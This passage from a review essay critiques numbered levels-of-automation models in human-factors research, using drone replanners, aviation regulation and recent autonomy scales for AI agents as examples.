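| Fly the route | Succeeds reliably | Can fly one drone at a time | An alert if the drone leaves its route |

The last column is more useful than "level 5" to someone designing a screen. Neelam Naikar made a related criticism in the special issue. According to Kaber's (2019) summary in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Naikar objected that levels describe who does what, but a flexible system also depends on who could do what if circumstances changed.

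Endsley replied that levels remain useful within a broader model. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) had already described three central choices about interaction: the level of automation, whether it adapts during use, and how much detail the operator has to specify. Display design is a further choice. Endsley thus answers the objection to using levels at all, but concedes that a level alone is not enough.

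Interdependence analysis is also incomplete. It can show that the operator and the software could both contribute to a decision, but the designer still has to specify what happens if they disagree or one of them does not respond in time.

### Levels as a plan for progress

The Defense Science Board, which had investigated the Patriot shootdowns, criticized levels in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. In a passage that Shneiderman (2020) quotes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the board called levels attractive but "unproductive" as the scientific basis for a development plan. The board thought levels focused too much attention on the computer and not enough on how it collaborates with the operator. The report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013).

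Designers can easily treat a numbered scale as a plan. If a drone is at level 5 this year, level 6 seems the natural target for next year, whether or not anyone needs it. In a 2019 talk, Kaber gave a reason to worry about raising automation one level at a time. Drivers who let the car deal with minor hazards get less practice, and may then do worse with the moderate hazards that the car cannot yet handle. If their skills fade faster than engineers can teach the car to handle those hazards, moving up a level could make driving more dangerous for some years.

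The board's criticism is weaker against the 2000 model, in which designers choose a level separately for each function. The board wanted designers to state explicitly which cognitive functions belonged to the person and which to the computer, and to allow for changes between phases of a mission. The 2000 procedure is close to this, except that it uses numbered levels.

### What a single number leaves out

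In the special issue, Christopher Miller objects that levels divide a continuous range of arrangements into blocks and treat everything in a block as the same. Miller gives the example of an ordinary email filter, which might delete some messages unseen, move others to a junk folder and leave doubtful ones in the inbox with a warning. Assigning one level to the whole filter would hide these differences, and even assigning a separate level to each stage would hide some of them.

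Kaliardos divides driving into speed, steering and event response, each with a normal mode and a fallback mode, which makes six combinations. Checking whether conditions are suitable doubles that to 12, and separating decisions from actions doubles it again to 24. Either a person or a machine could perform many of these, but SAE's scale has only six levels. Kaliardos accepts that the scale may suit its stated purpose of describing cars rather than prescribing how to build them. The loss of detail matters more when people use the scale for other purposes.

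The boundaries between levels can also be unclear. An FAA plan for urban air taxis has three categories of human involvement. In one, the person supervises the automation and can take full control at any time, while in another they monitor passively and the automation alerts them when they need to step in. Kaliardos observes that pilots of current aircraft already do both, and that alerts could belong in any of the three categories.

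Airlines have run into the same problem. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report to the FAA which found that several airlines had written policies based on a simple hierarchy of levels. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which have no natural order. After some experience, those airlines let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

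According to Kaliardos, the FAA does not use automation categories when it approves an aircraft design. Its specialists may examine hundreds of functions, and a category would hide the details they need. EASA's classes only help to decide which safety objectives apply, and the detailed examination still follows, so they are not necessarily a mistake. They could do harm if an applicant treated the class as a substitute for that examination.

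Miller grants that simplifying can be productive when it removes distracting detail and reveals a relationship between automation and performance. Wickens relies on this point in defending degrees of automation. The simple ranking predicted which group would recover faster in the 2025 air traffic experiment. Wickens also accepts that people's responses can change abruptly from one level to the next.

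### Predictions too weak to design with

Kaber wrote that a description of a level has "little import" for design if researchers cannot connect it to how people perform. Kaber thought that researchers would be able to make this connection with finer descriptions, and that designers should meanwhile keep using levels because they are convenient and nothing better is available.

Jamieson and Skraaning reject both reasons. They argue that a model that predicts poorly is not handy in a safety-critical system, and that the lack of a replacement does not make its predictions any better. They trace the idea back to the Fitts report and doubt that a theory still producing unreliable predictions after 65 years needs only more detail. They suspect the concept itself is at fault.

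The amount of data needed to test a finer model supports their doubts. A model with three levels for each of the four stages would have 81 combinations, and testing each one at two workloads and two degrees of reliability would take 324 conditions. With 94 people in each condition, as in the earlier estimate for the capsule task, researchers would need 30,456 participants. They could manage with far fewer if the effects of each stage added up, but Ruff and Calhoun's experiments with matched levels suggest that they do not.

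Jamieson and Skraaning also found that adjusting the level of automation did not help answer practical questions about a highly automated nuclear plant. Their team had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one system that coordinated the rest, and whether one operator should communicate with the automation privately or the whole crew should follow the exchange.

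They also describe a 2014 workshop on drilling automation, where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, presented two scales of automation and asked whether anyone there found the concept useful. Nobody said yes. This was only one room of engineers, and Kaber could cite the car industry's use of SAE's levels as a counterexample. But those levels are a negotiated vocabulary, and their popularity shows that people find them convenient to talk with. It doesn't show that the levels predict how drivers will behave, which is a higher standard.

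Sheridan defended levels by lowering expectations for them. EE World quotes his view that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be unachievable, and that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". If he is right, poor prediction is not a weakness specific to levels, because rival methods would predict poorly too. But his argument also undermines any confident rule about levels, including the rule that intermediate levels are best for fast-paced work.

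### High automation with high control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the assumption that more automation means less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and recommends aiming for plenty of both in complex tasks. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer sees the result in advance, can tap the screen to change the focus, and decides when to take the picture.

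A more serious example is a device that gives pain relief to hospital patients:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed dose | A machine varies the dose using sensors |
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software sets a suitable dose and explains any limit |

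Shneiderman thinks the right amount of human control depends on the task. An airbag or a pacemaker has to act too fast for a person to take part, while people ride bicycles or play the piano partly because they want to do it themselves. Shneiderman also warns against too much human control, as when a train driver can take a curve at a dangerous speed.

The framework is a good corrective to describing a whole product with one number, but it conflicts less with the 2000 model than Shneiderman suggests. The camera automates focusing and leaves the choice of moment to the photographer, so the two functions have different levels of automation. Shneiderman also reads the ten levels and four stages as aiming at full automation, although "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" recommended limiting the automation of risky decisions.

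The trade-off between human control and automation can remain for a single decision. When a patient squeezes the trigger for a dose and the software blocks it, only one of the two actions can take effect. A drone operator with an excellent map and several ways to adjust a route has a great deal of control, but if the operator gives no instruction, the drone still either turns or does not. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers have not yet developed objective measures of control and automation, so two designers might place the same system in different parts of the diagram.

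The critics also disagree with one another about whether to treat the machine as a partner. Johnson and colleagues treat it as a partner in joint activity, while Shneiderman argues that computers are not teammates and should support people as tools do. Kaliardos similarly objects that people often talk of "team members" instead of explaining clearly what the software is for. EASA, by contrast, defines class 2B as collaboration between a person and an AI system.

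### Two replanners at level 5

The two invented designs below for a drone replanner show how much these objections matter in practice. Both are at level 5 and propose a new route when a threat appears. Each of four drones raises one proposal a minute.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator sees | A list of waypoints | The old and new routes on a map, with threats and remaining fuel |
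| What the operator can do | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or move a waypoint |
| Time for a proper review | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Share of the operator's time | 133% | 53% |
| If the operator does not answer | The drone continues on its old route | The drone circles outside missile range |

With design A, the operator cannot keep up and must skip reviews or leave proposals unanswered. With design B, the operator has nearly half of each minute for other work. Researchers testing design A might conclude that management by consent fails with four drones, while those testing design B might conclude that it works. This may be one reason experiments at nominally the same level have produced conflicting results.

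Silence is harder to classify. The operator may be busy, may not have noticed the proposal, or may have doubts about it. Level 5 rules out flying the proposed route in all these cases, but the drone must still continue, circle or go home, and each choice has drawbacks. If design B's drone starts circling without approval, that is an automatic change of course, closer to level 7. A designer could call the system level 5 because the operator approves every new route, or level 7 because the drone sometimes turns by itself.

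The choice of level still matters. At level 5, unlike level 6, a bad route cannot take effect merely because the operator was busy. Designers still have to make this choice even if they have a better display or an analysis of who can help whom. The objections therefore hold against using a level to describe the whole system, but they are much weaker against using one to state who has final authority over a single decision.

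In a 2019 talk, Kaber suggested a similar division of labour. Designers would use levels early, to compare possible ways of dividing work between people and automation, and then use interdependence analysis for detailed design and prototype testing. Once the system was in use, they would study how people adapt to it. This sequence is a proposal, and some of the methods were still under development.

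### Levels for AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have proposed new scales for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with several steps, such as writing software or booking travel. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five levels by the user's role:

1. As an *operator*, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
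2. As a *collaborator*, the user plans and works alongside the agent.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an *approver*, the user is asked only about risky steps or obstacles.
5. As an *observer*, the user can watch and stop the agent but does not otherwise take part.

This partly meets the first objection, because each level describes what the person does. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability, so a developer can give a very capable agent a low level of autonomy. That allows Shneiderman's combination of powerful automation and human control.

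However, the scale still has only one dimension. An agent might search for flights without asking, consult the user about dates and request approval before paying, which puts it at three levels during one booking. The "approver" level also leaves the same details unspecified as level 5 does for the drones. Two agents could both ask for approval, one showing the exact payment and the other only a button marked "continue". The proposal discusses such design questions but does not measure how often people at each level catch an agent's mistakes, so it does not answer the complaint about weak predictions.

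Another 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, ranks agents by how much the model controls how the program runs. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model determines which tools to use and whether to continue, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. Johnson and colleagues' objection applies fully to this scale, which describes the machine and leaves out the user. But the paper uses the scale to argue that risk grows as people hand over control, and the omission matters less for that argument than it would for designing a screen.

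Aviation regulators are extending their classes in the same direction. In June, EASA (2026) proposed guidance for class 3, in which the person may be remote or absent, and took comments until August. In a paper presented to aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) keeps the numbered levels but warns that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask an applicant whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how the design handles alerts, explanations, overrides and training. An applicant would have to answer those questions separately for each of the two replanners, even if both belonged to the same class.
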